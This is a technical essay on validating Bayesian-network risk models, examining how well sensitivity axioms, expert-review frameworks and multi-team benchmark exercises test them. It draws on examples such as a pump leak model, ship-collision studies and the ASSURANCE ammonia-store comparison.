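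The axioms are also less demanding than they look. If "consistent" means that equal changes in an input have equal effects, every correctly computed network meets this condition for an input without parents when no observations are entered. The output is then linear in the input's probability. Raising the pump's probability of an aged seal from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.0031 to the output, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 must add the same amount. A different result would indicate a software error, so to that extent the test verifies the calculation rather than validating the model.

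Similarly, a network will always satisfy the axiom on combined changes if each cause makes the accident more likely whatever the states of the other causes. Experts who fill in a table of causes will naturally give higher probabilities to combinations with more causes present. If they do so throughout, their network will pass, however inaccurate the probabilities are.

### Published uses

Jones applied the axioms to a network that models filter bag failure at a British factory that makes carbon black, a fine carbon powder. The network estimated a 0.21 per cent chance of failure per day. When Jones set the operating temperature to "high", the figure rose to 15.89 per cent. It rose to 20.76 per cent with an aged bag, to 30.01 per cent with an operator of poor competence as well, and to 32.00 per cent when other equipment also failed. Jones concluded that the model satisfied the axioms.

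This test was narrower than the axioms, which require slight increases and decreases in each input. Jones set the probability of each cause to 100%, in only one order, and did not vary the last three causes separately.

The thesis also compares the network's failure rate of 0.21 per cent a day, or one failure every 476 days, with the factory's records, which show one failure in three years, or 0.09 per cent a day. Jones considered the network's figure more accurate, and using it shortened the recommended interval between inspections from 11 days to 7. The records are too sparse to show which rate is correct, because even if the network's rate were right, there would be a 33 per cent chance of at most one failure in three years. The axioms cannot show this either, because a network that estimated 0.09 per cent could also have passed.

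Fan and colleagues used two axioms, one on the direction of change and one on combined changes. They altered six selected factors by 10 per cent each, one after another. The probability that an accident was a collision rose from 20.3 per cent to 20.7 per cent after the first change and to 23.4 per cent after the last. The probabilities of the other eight accident types also rose at every step.

The researchers used the network itself to decide what to change. For each factor, they raised the probability of the state that made the accident type most likely and lowered the probability of the state that made it least likely. For the first factor, this has to raise the output. Later steps could fail only if the earlier, small changes had reversed the order of a factor's states, so the result was close to certain before they ran the test. The paper also calls the first accident type "grounding"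 when describing the test, although it had defined it as collision. The test would not reveal such a mix-up inside the network, because the figures rise for both types.

In *Application of Bayesian Networks in Quantitative Risk Assessment of Subsea Blowout Preventer*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2013) modelled the chance that a blowout preventer, a set of valves that can seal a well at the seabed, fails to close when needed. They found that mechanical and hydraulic factors mattered most and human factors less, while software and hardware had almost no influence. Their sensitivity analysis agreed with this ranking, and they wrote that the three-axiom analysis "partially validates" the model. The agreement adds little evidence for the model, since the ranking and the sensitivity analysis came from the same network.

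*Validation of risk analysis for ship collision in narrow waters* (2021) applied three axioms to a network that uses fuzzy logic to turn vague verbal judgements into numbers. The abstract gives the purpose as "to validate the results" and omits the word "partial". A safety manager who reads only the title and abstract could easily believe that someone had compared the estimated risk with real collisions, which the axioms do not require.

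### A tenfold error in the pump model

Dividing all four of the pump's release probabilities by ten lowers the output tenfold but leaves the ranking of causes unchanged. An analyst could make this error by misplacing a decimal point or by taking leak rates from a much safer kind of pump. The table compares the scaled model with the original. Its last column shows a different error, discussed below.

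| | Original | All release probabilities divided by ten | Probabilities for "aged only" and "overpressure only" swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of a release | 0.0065 | 0.00065 | 0.0080 |
| With ageing raised to 0.2 | 0.0096 | 0.00096 | 0.0141 |
| With overpressure raised to 0.1 | 0.0101 | 0.00101 | 0.0101 |
| With both raised | 0.0143 | 0.00143 | 0.0173 |
| Share of releases with an aged seal | 52% | 52% | 78% |
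| Share of releases with overpressure | 58% | 58% | 30% |

The scaled model satisfies all three axioms. Raising either input raises the output, equal changes have equal effects, and raising both inputs has a larger effect than raising only one. Mutual information falls to about a tenth of its former value, but the pressure log remains about twice as informative as the seal.

If a company tolerates at most 0.001 releases per pump-year, the pump is well over the limit under the original model and below it under the scaled model. The test gives no reason to prefer either model. The model would still pass if the analyst multiplied the original release probabilities by any positive factor up to 3.3, at which the largest would reach 1. The axioms are therefore compatible with any yearly probability from just above zero to 0.0217.

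A stricter tester could require the output to rise by a minimum amount. But to choose that amount, they would need to know how much real pumps' leak rates change as their seals age, which is the kind of information the table was supposed to contain.

### Errors that the tests reveal

The tests do expose some mistakes. For example, if an analyst swaps the figures for sound and aged seals, raising the probability of ageing from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the output from 0.031 to 0.028, and anyone who checks the direction of change will notice the error.

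The axiom on combined changes can reveal errors that a check on single inputs misses. Suppose the analyst swaps the last two release probabilities by mistake, so that overpressure leads to a release with a probability of 0.3 if the seal is sound and 0.05 if it has aged. Raising either input still raises the output. But raising overpressure alone gives 0.0301, and raising both inputs gives 0.0293. The second figure should be higher, so the analyst knows to check the table. This test is useful in a network with hundreds of entries, where nobody is likely to recalculate the output by hand.

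Sensitivity analysis can also show where better data would help most. Suppose experts think the 0.05 probability of a release under overpressure with a sound seal could be as low as 0.025 or as high as 0.10. The output could then range from 0.0054 to 0.0088, which is wider than the 0.0055 to 0.0075 found earlier for the most doubtful entry, the one with both conditions present. Overpressure with a sound seal is also nine times as common as the two conditions together, so records of it will accumulate faster. An engineer with a limited budget should therefore collect data on overpressure with a sound seal first.

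This advice is only as reliable as the network, though, because the slopes depend on estimates of how often each combination of conditions occurs, and those estimates may be wrong too.

### Using the tests to support a ranking

These tests are not enough, even when an analyst claims only a ranking of causes. The tenfold error leaves the ranking intact, but other errors that pass the tests can reverse it. In the last column of the table, the analyst has swapped the release probabilities for "aged seal only" and "overpressure only", which were 0.02 and 0.05. The model still satisfies every axiom, but ageing is now present in 78 per cent of releases and overpressure in 30 per cent, so a company that relied on it would spend its money on seals when it should be controlling pressure.

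An engineer who already knew that overpressure was the greater danger would spot the mistake. That knowledge would have to come from experience or records, because the axioms do not specify which cause should rank first.

A ranking can also depend on the measure. In Fan and colleagues' network, a ship's gross tonnage (a measure of its size) ranks above its hull type by mutual information, with 0.124 bits against 0.101. The researchers also made each state of a factor certain in turn and averaged the largest rise and the largest fall in the probability of an accident type. For example, the probability of a collision rose from 20.3 to 39.8 per cent for ships on passage and fell to 2.99 per cent for ships that were towing, which gives ship operation a score of 18.4 for collisions. Averaged over all nine accident types, hull type scored 6.28 and gross tonnage 5.03, which reverses their order.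 One likely reason is that mutual information gives rare states little weight, whereas this score counts them as much as common ones. Two-thirds of the ships had steel hulls, so the less common materials could raise the score for hull type without adding much information overall.

A ranking may hold steady in a sensitivity analysis only because the input being varied could not change it. Eleye-Datubo and colleagues compared four hypothetical options for improving survival in an evacuation. They varied the probability of a spreading fire from 0 to 1, and the same option ranked first throughout. The money values they had assumed for the options, which they held fixed, guaranteed this. With those values, the top option beats the others whenever the probability of launching the lifeboat exceeds 1 in 11, and on their figures that probability stays above 0.3 even if fire is impossible.

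Sensitivity analysis also cannot identify causes missing from the network. If corrosion causes half of all real releases but the network has no variable for it, changing ageing or overpressure will not show that corrosion should rank first.

Analysts could make a ranking more informative by reporting how large an error would overturn it. In the original pump model, ageing overtakes overpressure as the more common condition in releases if the release probability for an aged seal alone rises from 0.02 to above 0.0237. The ranking is fragile because an error of less than a fifth in one entry would reverse it. To judge whether the true probability might be that high, the analyst needs leak records for aged seals or the opinion of someone who has worked with them.

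## Expert review and the seven-test validity framework

An expert may know things about a real system that its network lacks. A maintenance engineer, for example, may remember how often old seals leak or notice that the network omits corrosion. Analysts commonly use this knowledge by showing experts the finished network and asking whether they agree with it. Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013) argue in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks* that this check is necessary but not sufficient. They propose seven tests, many of which an analyst can run without data.

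They wrote the paper while building a network for Australia's customs and border service that models how long arriving passengers take to get through an airport. They consider a model valid if it describes both what a system produces and the mechanism that produces it. They assume that a true model exists, although nobody can observe it, and that each test adds evidence about how well the network matches it. They set no pass marks and leave quantifying the tests to later work, so two reviewers could run the same test and reach different conclusions.

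### Where a network can go wrong

Pitchforth and Mengersen name four sources of confidence in a network: its structure, its discretisation, its parameters and its behaviour.

Structure means the choice of variables and arrows. The pump network has no variable for corrosion, so its structure is poor if corrosion causes many leaks. Discretisation is the division of continuous quantities into a few states, which always loses information. The pump network has only two states for the seal, aged or not aged, so a seal one day past the age limit has the same probability of leaking as one ten years past it. The parameters are the entries in the conditional probability tables. Behaviour is the output from running all or part of the network.

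The framework recommends doing the first three tests before looking at the network's behaviour. A reviewer who looked only at the yearly total might otherwise approve the pump network with 0.0065 in every row of its release table, even though neither cause would then have any effect.

### The seven tests

The seven types of validity come from psychometrics, the science of measuring traits that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. Pitchforth and Mengersen combined them with checks from system dynamics, a method of simulating complex systems. The table shows how each type of validity applies to the pump.

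| Validity | What the reviewer does | A question about the pump network |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Places the model within the existing literature | Which published models of leaks and seal failures are its close relatives? |
| Face | Asks experts whether each part looks as they expect | Would a maintenance engineer expect an aged seal to leak in 2 years out of 100? |
| Content | Checks that the model has all the relevant factors and states, and no others | Is corrosion missing? |
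| Concurrent | Compares part of the network with the matching part of another | Does a compressor network treat seal ageing in the same way? |
| Convergent | Compares the model with models of similar systems | Does it resemble networks for leaks from other equipment? |
| Discriminant | Compares the model with models of different systems | Does it differ from a network for electrical faults in the same pump? |
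| Predictive | Runs the model and compares its behaviour with that of the system or of another model | Do pumps leak as often as the network predicts? |

Almost any network will pass the nomological test. According to the paper that proposed the framework, networks should fail it only in fields such as advanced physics, where new findings can overturn the whole discipline. The test is useful mainly because it shows the reviewer which related models to use in later comparisons.

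Content validity covers details as well as missing causes. One of the paper's examples is a variable with the states "above twelve people" and "below twelve people", which leaves no state for exactly twelve. The reviewer also compares the network's probabilities with published ones, and the builders must justify any large difference. This comparison could expose the tenfold error that the three-axiom test misses, because the pump's release probabilities would be far below the rates in the leak databases. It would not reveal that an analyst had wrongly used offshore rates for a refinery, since the network would match its source exactly.

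Concurrent and convergent validity depend on other models being right, and on the builders not having copied from them. Pitchforth and Mengersen prefer comparison networks based on data, but they also recommend reusing parts of other networks to save work. A reused part will match its source automatically, so comparing the two provides no evidence of validity.

Discriminant validity is easy to establish if the comparison model comes from a distant enough field. Even a very bad airport network should look unlike a model of students' progress through school. The paper therefore suggests a comparison model from a field close to the subject. It also describes a version of the test in which experts try to pick out the correct network from several variants. Readers can easily interpret the result by comparing it with guessing. If five experts each guessed among five variants, all five would be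 right about once in 3,000 trials. But success would show only that the network matches what experts believe.

### Asking the people who built the model

Psychometricians consider face validity the weakest of the seven because it rests on a general impression. Pitchforth and Mengersen add that the usual way of testing it suffers from criterion contamination, meaning that the material used to build a model is also used to judge it. Experts who supplied the model's structure and numbers will seldom object when asked to judge it. Pitchforth and Mengersen note "very few cases where the experts disagree with their own judgment".

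The proposed remedy is to divide the experts into two groups, one to build the network and one to judge it. If there are too few experts for that, each can work on a different part of the network, or assess their own answers from a rival's point of view. The reviewer should also ask about the arrows, the states and the probabilities separately, because an expert who glances at a whole diagram may approve the arrows without considering the probabilities.

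Researchers who cite the framework do not always follow this advice. *What is an expert?* describes a network that rates the expertise of taxonomists, the biologists who classify species. Its developers assessed five of the seven types of validity by showing the structure to the same experts who supplied the weights for its variables, and reported that nobody raised concerns. In *Systems Modelling of the Socio-Technical Aspects of Residential Electricity Use*, the project's own working group and industry partners reviewed the network. In both cases the reviewers had helped to make the network, so their silence or approval is weak evidence that it is valid.

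Software may be part of the reason. According to *BARD* (2020), which describes a tool for building networks in groups, the common packages support validation with data but not structured validation by experts. *BARD* offers group deliberation as a further form of validation. Deliberation can expose mistakes, but the validation is still contaminated if the same group builds the network and discusses it.

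Other teams have used reviewers who took no part in the elicitation. For *Assessing the impact of AI-enabled BIM digital twins on construction risks*, a study of building projects in Jordan, five senior construction experts reviewed the structure and the main probability tables. They found the directions of influence and the sizes of the probabilities plausible.

*Bayesian belief network modelling of household food security in rural South Africa* used a more probing method. The arrows in a network imply that certain variables are independent once others are known, and this network implied more than 8,000 such relations. The researchers picked 34, favouring those that seemed counter-intuitive, and checked them with a new set of experts. In the pump network, a reviewer could ask an engineer whether knowing that a line had gone over pressure would make them more suspicious of the seal, even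 before any leak. Answering yes would mean rejecting the assumption that ageing and overpressure are independent, which the engineer might never have noticed in the diagram.

Separate groups do not guarantee independent opinions, because experts in a small industry read the same reports and attend the same courses. The judges also need relevant experience. Suppose five engineers have each looked after 15 pumps for ten years. If each pump's yearly probability of a release is 0.0065, the chance that none of the engineers has seen one is less than 1 per cent. If the probability is ten times lower, the chance is 61 per cent. Such a panel could probably detect a tenfold error.

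Experts have much less experience to draw on when they review the probability of a major accident. If a fire has a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 at each plant, and five engineers have each spent 30 years at a different plant, there is a 98.5 per cent chance that none of them has seen such a fire. If the true probability is ten times higher, the chance is still 86 per cent. These engineers can say whether valves stick as often as the network assumes, but they have almost no experience with which to judge its estimate for the fire.

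### Predictive validity without data

Pitchforth and Mengersen argue that an analyst can test a network's predictive validity even when data are lacking, by comparing the network with a hypothesised model. Experts might produce this model from case studies or by walking through scenarios step by step. They cite a 2009 study of construction delays by Luu and colleagues as one of the few to have tried something like this.

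If such a comparison reveals a disagreement, at least one of the models must be wrong. Agreement shows only that the people behind the two models hold similar beliefs, which could all be wrong in the same direction. The paper proposing the framework remarks that many existing tests reflect a model's reliability instead of its validity, and this criticism also applies to the framework itself.

They also recommend the extreme-conditions test, in which the analyst sets variables to extreme values for which the outcome is known. If no passengers arrive at the airport, the network should assign a probability of 1 to none being processed. The analyst can apply the test to a pair of variables or to the whole network.

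An analyst could add a variable for whether someone has isolated and drained the pump. A drained pump cannot leak, so a network that gave any release probability other than zero would contain an error. But the version with every release probability divided by ten passes this test, because a tenth of zero is zero.

A condition that makes a leak certain is more revealing. If the pump runs with its seal removed, the probability should be 1, but the scaled network would give 0.1. The analyst would find the mistake if it affected that row of the table. If someone had divided only the four ordinary rows by ten, the network would pass both extreme tests and still underestimate the yearly risk tenfold, because most of the risk comes from the conditions between the extremes.

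The other tests in this group are sensitivity analysis, covered in the previous section, and qualitative features analysis, in which the analyst checks whether the simulated behaviour follows an expected pattern. The tests in this group can all expose a faulty model, but none can show that an estimated accident probability is close to the real frequency, which is what most readers would take "predictive validity" to mean.

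*Probabilistic approach for characterising the static risk of ships using Bayesian networks* applies the label "predictive validity" to a quantitative assessment that consisted of a sensitivity analysis. The analysis showed that the network was consistent with other studies and with the Ship Risk Profile, a set of criteria that port authorities use to select ships for inspection. Some consistency with the profile was to be expected, because the network's variables came from it. The predictive test of the taxonomists' network used invented people at early, middle and late career stages.

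*Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (2026) is more open about this problem. It compares two ways of filling in a network that helps a company choose software projects. The company's staff labelled the test scenarios, and the paper states that these labels are expectations, not observed outcomes. It also warns against treating its reconstructions of past decisions as predictions, because some of the network's inputs came from meetings held after those decisions.

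### From airports to shipping

In *Applying a validation framework to a working airport terminal model*, Pitchforth, Wu and Mengersen (2014) applied the framework to the kind of system that had prompted it. A model is much easier to test at an airport than on an oil platform because passengers arrive every day. An operator can soon compare predicted processing times with real ones, and the experts who judge the network see the outcome constantly.

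Two maritime studies have each applied some, but not all, of the seven tests to models of shipping accidents. *A framework for risk analysis of maritime transportation systems* (Goerlandt and Montewka, 2015) presents a network for oil spills after tanker collisions in the Gulf of Finland. *Towards an evidence-based probabilistic risk model for ship-grounding accidents* (Mazaheri, Montewka and Kujala, 2016) presents one built from 115 grounding reports and 90 incident reports.

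| Validity | Goerlandt and Montewka: oil spills | Mazaheri and colleagues: groundings |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | No test | Map of distances from other networks, based on the researchers' judgement |
| Face | The researchers' own assessment | The researchers' own checks against diagrams of the reported accidents |
| Content | Brief assessment, with reference to their review of evidence and assumptions | Argument that the factors came from real accidents |
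| Concurrent | Comparison with other oil-spill models | Comparison with two earlier grounding networks |
| Convergent | No separate test | No separate test |
| Discriminant | No test | No test |
| Predictive | Sensitivity and qualitative features only | Sensitivity and qualitative features only |

Goerlandt and Montewka could not usefully compare their results with accidents, because the area had no reported accidental tanker spills from 1998 to 2014. In their model, the probability of a collision spill is about 0.006 a year. At that rate, the chance of 17 years without a spill would be 90 per cent, and even at ten times that rate it would be 35 per cent.

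They checked qualitative features instead. The expected spill was 29.8 tonnes a year overall, 55.9 for laden tankers, 1.3 for tankers in ballast, which carry no cargo, and zero when the tanker was the striking ship. A network that got this pattern wrong would need repair, but the pattern would be just as sensible if every collision probability were ten times too high.

The concurrent test had no clear way to fail. The network shared its sequence of encounter, impact, hull damage and outflow with other models, which the researchers took as support. It gave lower probabilities for large spills than two earlier models of the Gulf. The researchers noted that the earlier models also covered groundings, and concluded that their own was more accurate because the earlier ones used simple outflow calculations that other researchers had criticised. That criticism came from outside the test, and the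 comparison alone could not show which model was right.

Goerlandt and Montewka state that the tests do not prove the results correct. They do not believe in a "true" risk that a model could match, and they want the network only to be plausible enough to support discussion. Pitchforth and Mengersen, by contrast, assume a true model. Goerlandt and Montewka nevertheless discuss absolute numbers, suggesting that someone could use the results to argue that the Gulf's capacity to deal with 30,000 tonnes of spilled oil is sufficient, or even excessive, for tanker collisions. They add that fire, explosion or sinking could cause larger spills, for which they had little evidence. A government that wanted to cut the capacity would need to know how often large spills happen, which none of the five tests can establish.

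In the grounding study, more than one test reused material from which the network had been built. Mazaheri and colleagues define face validity as approval from domain experts, but they did the checking themselves, using diagrams of the same accidents they had used to build the network. Their concurrent test compared the estimated probability of a grounding, 0.0000162, with 0.0000104 from DNV's network and 0.0000337 from one by Hänninen and colleagues. They considered the agreement acceptable, but they had taken many of their network's 1,065 probabilities from earlier publications, including those on the other two networks. Even with shared inputs, the highest estimate was more than three times the lowest, and they had not said in advance how large a difference would count against the model.

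They also counted contrasting results from the sensitivity analysis as support, so a reader can't tell what result would have made them doubt the network. No variable had a dominant effect on the probability of grounding, which they called desirable because errors in single inputs would then matter less. Several variables did matter for loss of control and being off course, and they found that this agreed with expectations.

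Where enough records exist, analysts can test a network's predictions against recorded outcomes. Hänninen and Kujala (2014), in *Bayesian network modeling of Port State Control inspection findings*, trained networks on Finnish inspections of ships in port, together with accident and incident records. They compared two learning algorithms by how well the networks fitted the data and by tenfold cross-validation, in which a network is trained on nine-tenths of the records and tested on the rest, and the process is repeated until every tenth has served as the test. These checks fall under predictive validity, one of the seven types, and use real outcomes, whereas the oil-spill and grounding studies used expectations.

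### Recent uses and the accuracy of expert approval

Language models have introduced a new form of contamination. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) used one to fill in a network about customers' intention to seek Ayurvedic care (traditional Indian medicine). For face validation, the researchers compared the network with 11 predictions from theories of health behaviour, such as that people who see more barriers to treatment will be less inclined to seek it. The network was consistent with seven and contradicted three. The language model's training data very likely included these theories, so the researchers may have been checking the network against the same material that shaped it.

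Random or systematically biased tables could have produced this pattern, contrary to the paper's conclusion. If each prediction had an even chance of being right, at least seven of the 11 would be right 27 per cent of the time. Halving every estimated probability of a high intention would be a serious bias, but it would not change the direction of any effect.

A medical study comes close to testing whether expert approval is a good guide to accuracy. Hill, Joyner and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support*, built a network to help clinicians recognise rare but dangerous causes of low back pain. They ran the nomological, face, content and predictive tests but left out the other three because they could find no suitable model for comparison. Five spinal experts who had not helped to build the network reviewed it, and the researchers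 separately entered patient cases and examined the outputs.

The outside experts found problems with the part of the network that deals with fractures but considered the rest acceptable. In the case tests, the network also performed worse on fractures than on cancer, inflammatory conditions and cauda equina syndrome, a compression of the nerves at the base of the spine. This is a better result than general approval, because the experts identified a specific weakness that also appeared in the tests.

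The two tests were not fully independent, though. Hill and colleagues describe the cases as having known outcomes, but 16 of the 19 starting cases came from a published consensus study, which graded them from low to high risk. In the abstract, they describe the comparison as one with the clinical judgement of spinal experts. For those cases, the study measured whether one group of specialists agreed with another. It also covered only one network with a few conditions, too little to estimate how often experts approve a wrong model.

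## Independent repeat analyses and benchmark exercises

In a repeat analysis, two or more teams estimate the same risk without seeing each other's results. A benchmark exercise is a repeat analysis in which coordinators organise the work and compare the answers. Unlike experts reviewing a finished network, the teams have no existing answer to approve.

Comparing estimates from independent teams can reveal errors without any accident records. If the highest estimate of a leak's frequency is 100 times the lowest, at least one of the two must be wrong by a factor of ten or more, whatever the true frequency is. In general, if the teams are estimating the same thing, either the highest or the lowest estimate must be wrong by at least the square root of the ratio between them.

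Agreement between teams is weaker evidence, because a comparison reveals only the errors that differ between them. Teams that take their leak rates from the same database, for example, share its errors.

### Two exercises on ammonia stores

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated the first large exercise on chemical plants from 1988 to 1990, and Amendola, Contini and Ziomas published an account of it in 1992. Eleven teams analysed an ammonia store. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists the store's parts as a sea terminal, a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, a pipeline and pressurised storage. One participant, the consultancy Technica, planned to analyse the plant twice with its own software, once on default settings and once with more carefully prepared data.

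The teams' results differed greatly. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) report in *ASSURANCE* that the exercise did not reveal the sources of the differences in enough detail. Some of the analyses had to be wrong, but nobody could say how much of the spread came from disagreement about how often pipes break and how much from disagreement about which pipes to count.

The successor project, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 and aimed to answer that question. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, describe how seven teams, including DNV and Britain's Health and Safety Executive, analysed another ammonia store. The teams all received the same documents, one site visit and the same answers to their questions. Each team identified the hazards, calculated the risks in its own way and then recalculated the frequencies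 under common assumptions.

None of the seven teams used a Bayesian network. Four used fault trees, event trees (diagrams of the possible outcomes of a failure) or both. Two applied general industry failure rates without adjusting them for the plant's safety measures. The seventh counted how many independent failures each accident would require instead of giving frequencies.

All seven teams found the most important hazards, but the six that made numerical estimates differed greatly on how often the accidents would happen. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for the 11 events the teams had in common.

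| Event | Teams' own assumptions | Common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Major leak from 8-inch feed pipe | 42 | 26 |
| Break in 4-inch pipe to users | 12 | 19 |
| Rupture of 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of 20-inch pipe | 100 | 15 |
| Rupture of 4-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 620 |
| Failure of truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of refrigerated tank | 100 | 50 |
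| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Rupture of a ship's tank | 250 | 250 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

### How much of the disagreement was about scope

Estimates for the 10-inch pipe ranged from one rupture in 50 million years to one in 2,500 years, largely because the teams assumed different lengths of pipe and different amounts of time in use. A failure rate of 1 in 10 million per metre of pipe per year, applied to 100 metres in use for 20 hours a year, gives roughly the lowest estimate. Another team used a rate twice as high but applied it to 900 metres in use all year, which gives about one rupture in 5,600 years. These two results differ by a factor of nearly 8,000, of which only a factor of two comes from the difference in failure rates.

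The recalculation removed such differences by setting the length of each pipe at 10 metres and fixing the hours of use for three pipes, the number of deliveries and the number of tanks in service. The spread for the 10-inch pipe then fell from 20,000 to 6, and the median spread across the 11 events fell from about 150 to 44. By the square-root rule, at least one team was still wrong by a factor of more than six on the median event.

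Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as basically a factor of 10 to 100, except for the truck unloading arm, but their figures show spreads above 100 for four of the 11 events. For the truck's tank, the spread grew because one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold. The team's first estimate matches a failure rate of 6.5 in a million per tank-year, scaled to ten hours a year on site. Its second is close to the unscaled rate, so the team may have left out the scaling. If so, this was a verification error that was noticeable only by comparison with the other teams' estimates.

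For the truck unloading arm, one team estimated a failure every 480 years, while the others' estimates ranged from one in 170,000 years to one in nearly 7 million. The first team arrived at its higher frequency by dividing the event into four causes: mechanical rupture, a truck moving by accident, a defective flange (the joint between two pipes) and a badly connected flange. General failure data existed only for mechanical rupture, so the analysts had to guess the frequencies of the other three causes, and these guesses made up most of the estimate.

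Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate exceptionally pessimistic and note that the spread would shrink to the usual range without it. But drivers do move trucks too early and workers do connect hoses badly, so the estimate may have come from the most complete of the six analyses. Relying on the majority of teams would favour causes that have published data. Counting failures would be a much better test, because the high estimate implies about 21 failures in 100,000 truck unloadings and the next highest implies 0.06.

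Removing differences in scope also removes some of the uncertainty that matters in practice. A regulator usually receives one analysis of a plant, in which the analysts have already decided which pipes to include and what counts as a rupture. Lauridsen and colleagues call the variation from such choices "operational" uncertainty. The wider spread in the table is relevant to anyone relying on a single report, although some of it arose because the teams had limited contact with the plant's staff and a poorly worded list of events. The narrower spread is a better guide to how far analysts disagree about failure rates.

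The error range in a single analysis may understate how much results differ between teams. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise on system reliability in which the teams' own error ranges were much narrower than the spread between their results.

### Rankings and safety distances

The six numerical teams agreed more closely on rankings than on frequencies. In their first calculations, four of them ranked the ship unloading arm first among the 11 events. After the recalculation, all six did, even though their estimates of its frequency differed by a factor of more than 600. This fits the earlier point that a model can rank causes correctly while getting every probability wrong. The agreement does not prove that the ranking was right, because the teams drew on a common pool of published failure data and sometimes took different numbers from the same source.

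The team that counted failures produced nearly the opposite ranking, with the ship unloading arm among the least likely events and the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely. The other teams ranked the truck's tank at or near the bottom. The failure-counting method treated all safeguards as equal, but two weak safeguards may fail together far more often than one strong safeguard fails alone, so a count of safeguards cannot replace a probability.

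The teams' estimates of harm also varied. If a ship's tank ruptures, some of the refrigerated ammonia dissolves in the water and the rest evaporates. Estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8 to 60 per cent. In the worse of two weather conditions, estimates of how far a lethal concentration would spread ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

For the refrigerated tank, the teams defined "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some assumed the whole contents would enter the air at once. Others assumed the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one team assumed 40 per cent of the roof would break. Lauridsen and colleagues rate the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty in the final risk, ahead of failure rates and computer models.

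Attia and Sinha, in *Reliability of Quantitative risk analysis through an industrial case study*, found the same kind of problem within one widely used model. When they applied it to an offshore gas platform, the choice between two criteria for classifying a release as continuous or instantaneous changed the calculated toxic consequences by a factor of more than 31. They also note that the model's general failure rates came from refineries and petrochemical plants, not offshore installations. Saturnino, Àgueda and colleagues (2025) compare the software used to calculate such consequences in *Exploring discrepancies between consequence analysis software*.

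These differences affect where people may build houses, because planners often use individual risk, the yearly probability that an accident at the plant would kill someone who stayed at a given spot all the time. At the time of ASSURANCE, Dutch policy set a limit of 1 in 100,000 for existing plants and 1 in a million for new ones. Among the five teams with comparable results, the average distance at which risk fell to the limit for existing plants ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres, so land that met the limit in one team's analysis could exceed it in another's. The range for the stricter limit was narrower, from 820 to 1,676 metres.

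### Agreement through common rules

A Dutch comparison produced much closer agreement. *Benchmark risk analysis models* (Ale, Golbach and colleagues, 2002) compared five combinations of method and software on an imaginary plant at a randomly chosen site in the Netherlands. The plant included flammable and toxic substances, vessels and pipes, so that the exercise would cover many of the scenarios in a real analysis. Laheij, Ale and Post (2003) addressed the subject at a European safety conference in *Benchmark risk analysis models used in the Netherlands*.

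The organisers asked participants to follow the "coloured books", a set of Dutch guidelines. Every participant departed from them in some way, because of the software, for convenience or on principle. Even so, the results were largely within a factor of ten of each other. RIVM (2002), the Dutch public health institute that published the study, calls this a tremendous improvement on earlier exercises. The participants' results differed little for events that the books cover and more where the method was less well established.

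RIVM concluded that analysts' results could hardly agree more closely unless the law required them to follow the books. The Netherlands later prescribed a detailed manual and a single software package for land-use calculations. Common rules are fair to companies, since a plant's permit should not depend on which consultant the company hires. But they also make agreement between analysts weaker evidence of accuracy. If the manual gives a failure rate that is five times too low, every analyst who follows it will repeat the error, and a benchmark will still show close agreement.

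Agreement between methods with separate origins deserves more weight. In *An international comparison of four quantitative risk assessment approaches*, Gooijer, Cornil and Lenoble (2011) applied British, French, Walloon and Dutch methods to a fictitious liquefied petroleum gas plant. The methods gave similar results, although they calculated risk differently and some counted deaths while others counted damage to health. However, regulators may have chosen each method partly because it led to workable distances, in which case the similarity would reflect planning policy more than the actual risk of accidents.

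### Ship collisions

Repeat analyses of shipping are also difficult because most collision models multiply two quantities that depend on each other. These are the number of encounters in which ships would collide if nobody acted and the causation factor, which is the probability that the crews fail to avoid the collision. Some analysts obtain the causation factor from a Bayesian network.

Using one collision model's causation factor in another can give the wrong collision frequency, even when neither model contains a mistake. Suppose one model counts 2,000 encounters a year and uses a causation factor of 1 in 10,000, which gives 0.2 collisions a year. A second model defines encounters more strictly and counts 400, so it needs a factor of 1 in 2,000 to reach the same total. With the first model's factor, it would give only 0.04. In *A Method for Assessing a Causation Factor for a Geometrical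 MDTC Model*, Montewka, Goerlandt and colleagues derive a factor for their own model instead of borrowing one, covering three types of ship encounter in the traffic at a chosen location. The review *Quantitative Ship Collision Frequency Estimation Models* confirms that models detect possible collisions in different ways.

Goerlandt's doctoral thesis, *Risk analysis in maritime transportation* (2015), includes two case studies of the reliability of maritime risk models. For some applications, they confirmed earlier claims that such models give unreliable support for decisions. In a 2014 paper included in the thesis, Goerlandt and Kujala compared approaches to modelling ship-to-ship collisions and found low reliability between methods. They studied collision models in general, not Bayesian networks specifically.

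An analyst can hide this kind of disagreement by tuning each model's causation factor until the predicted number of collisions matches the number recorded on the waterway. The models' totals will then agree, even if one places most of the risk at a ferry crossing and the other in a narrow channel. A useful repeat analysis would therefore compare where each model places the risk as well as the totals, particularly if a coastguard is deciding where to station a tug.

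### The missing exercise on Bayesian networks

There seems to be no published exercise in which several teams independently built Bayesian networks for the same installation or waterway. The nearest equivalent is the comparison of three grounding networks in the previous section. Because those networks shared some inputs, their results probably differ less than those of independent teams would.

The ammonia results are still relevant to Bayesian networks because a team building one must also decide how many metres of pipe to include, what "rupture" means and which database to trust. It will usually need expert estimates for combinations of conditions too. A network would not have prevented most of the disagreements Lauridsen and colleagues found, but it might have made some easier to see, since an arrow or state that one team includes and another omits is visible in the diagram.

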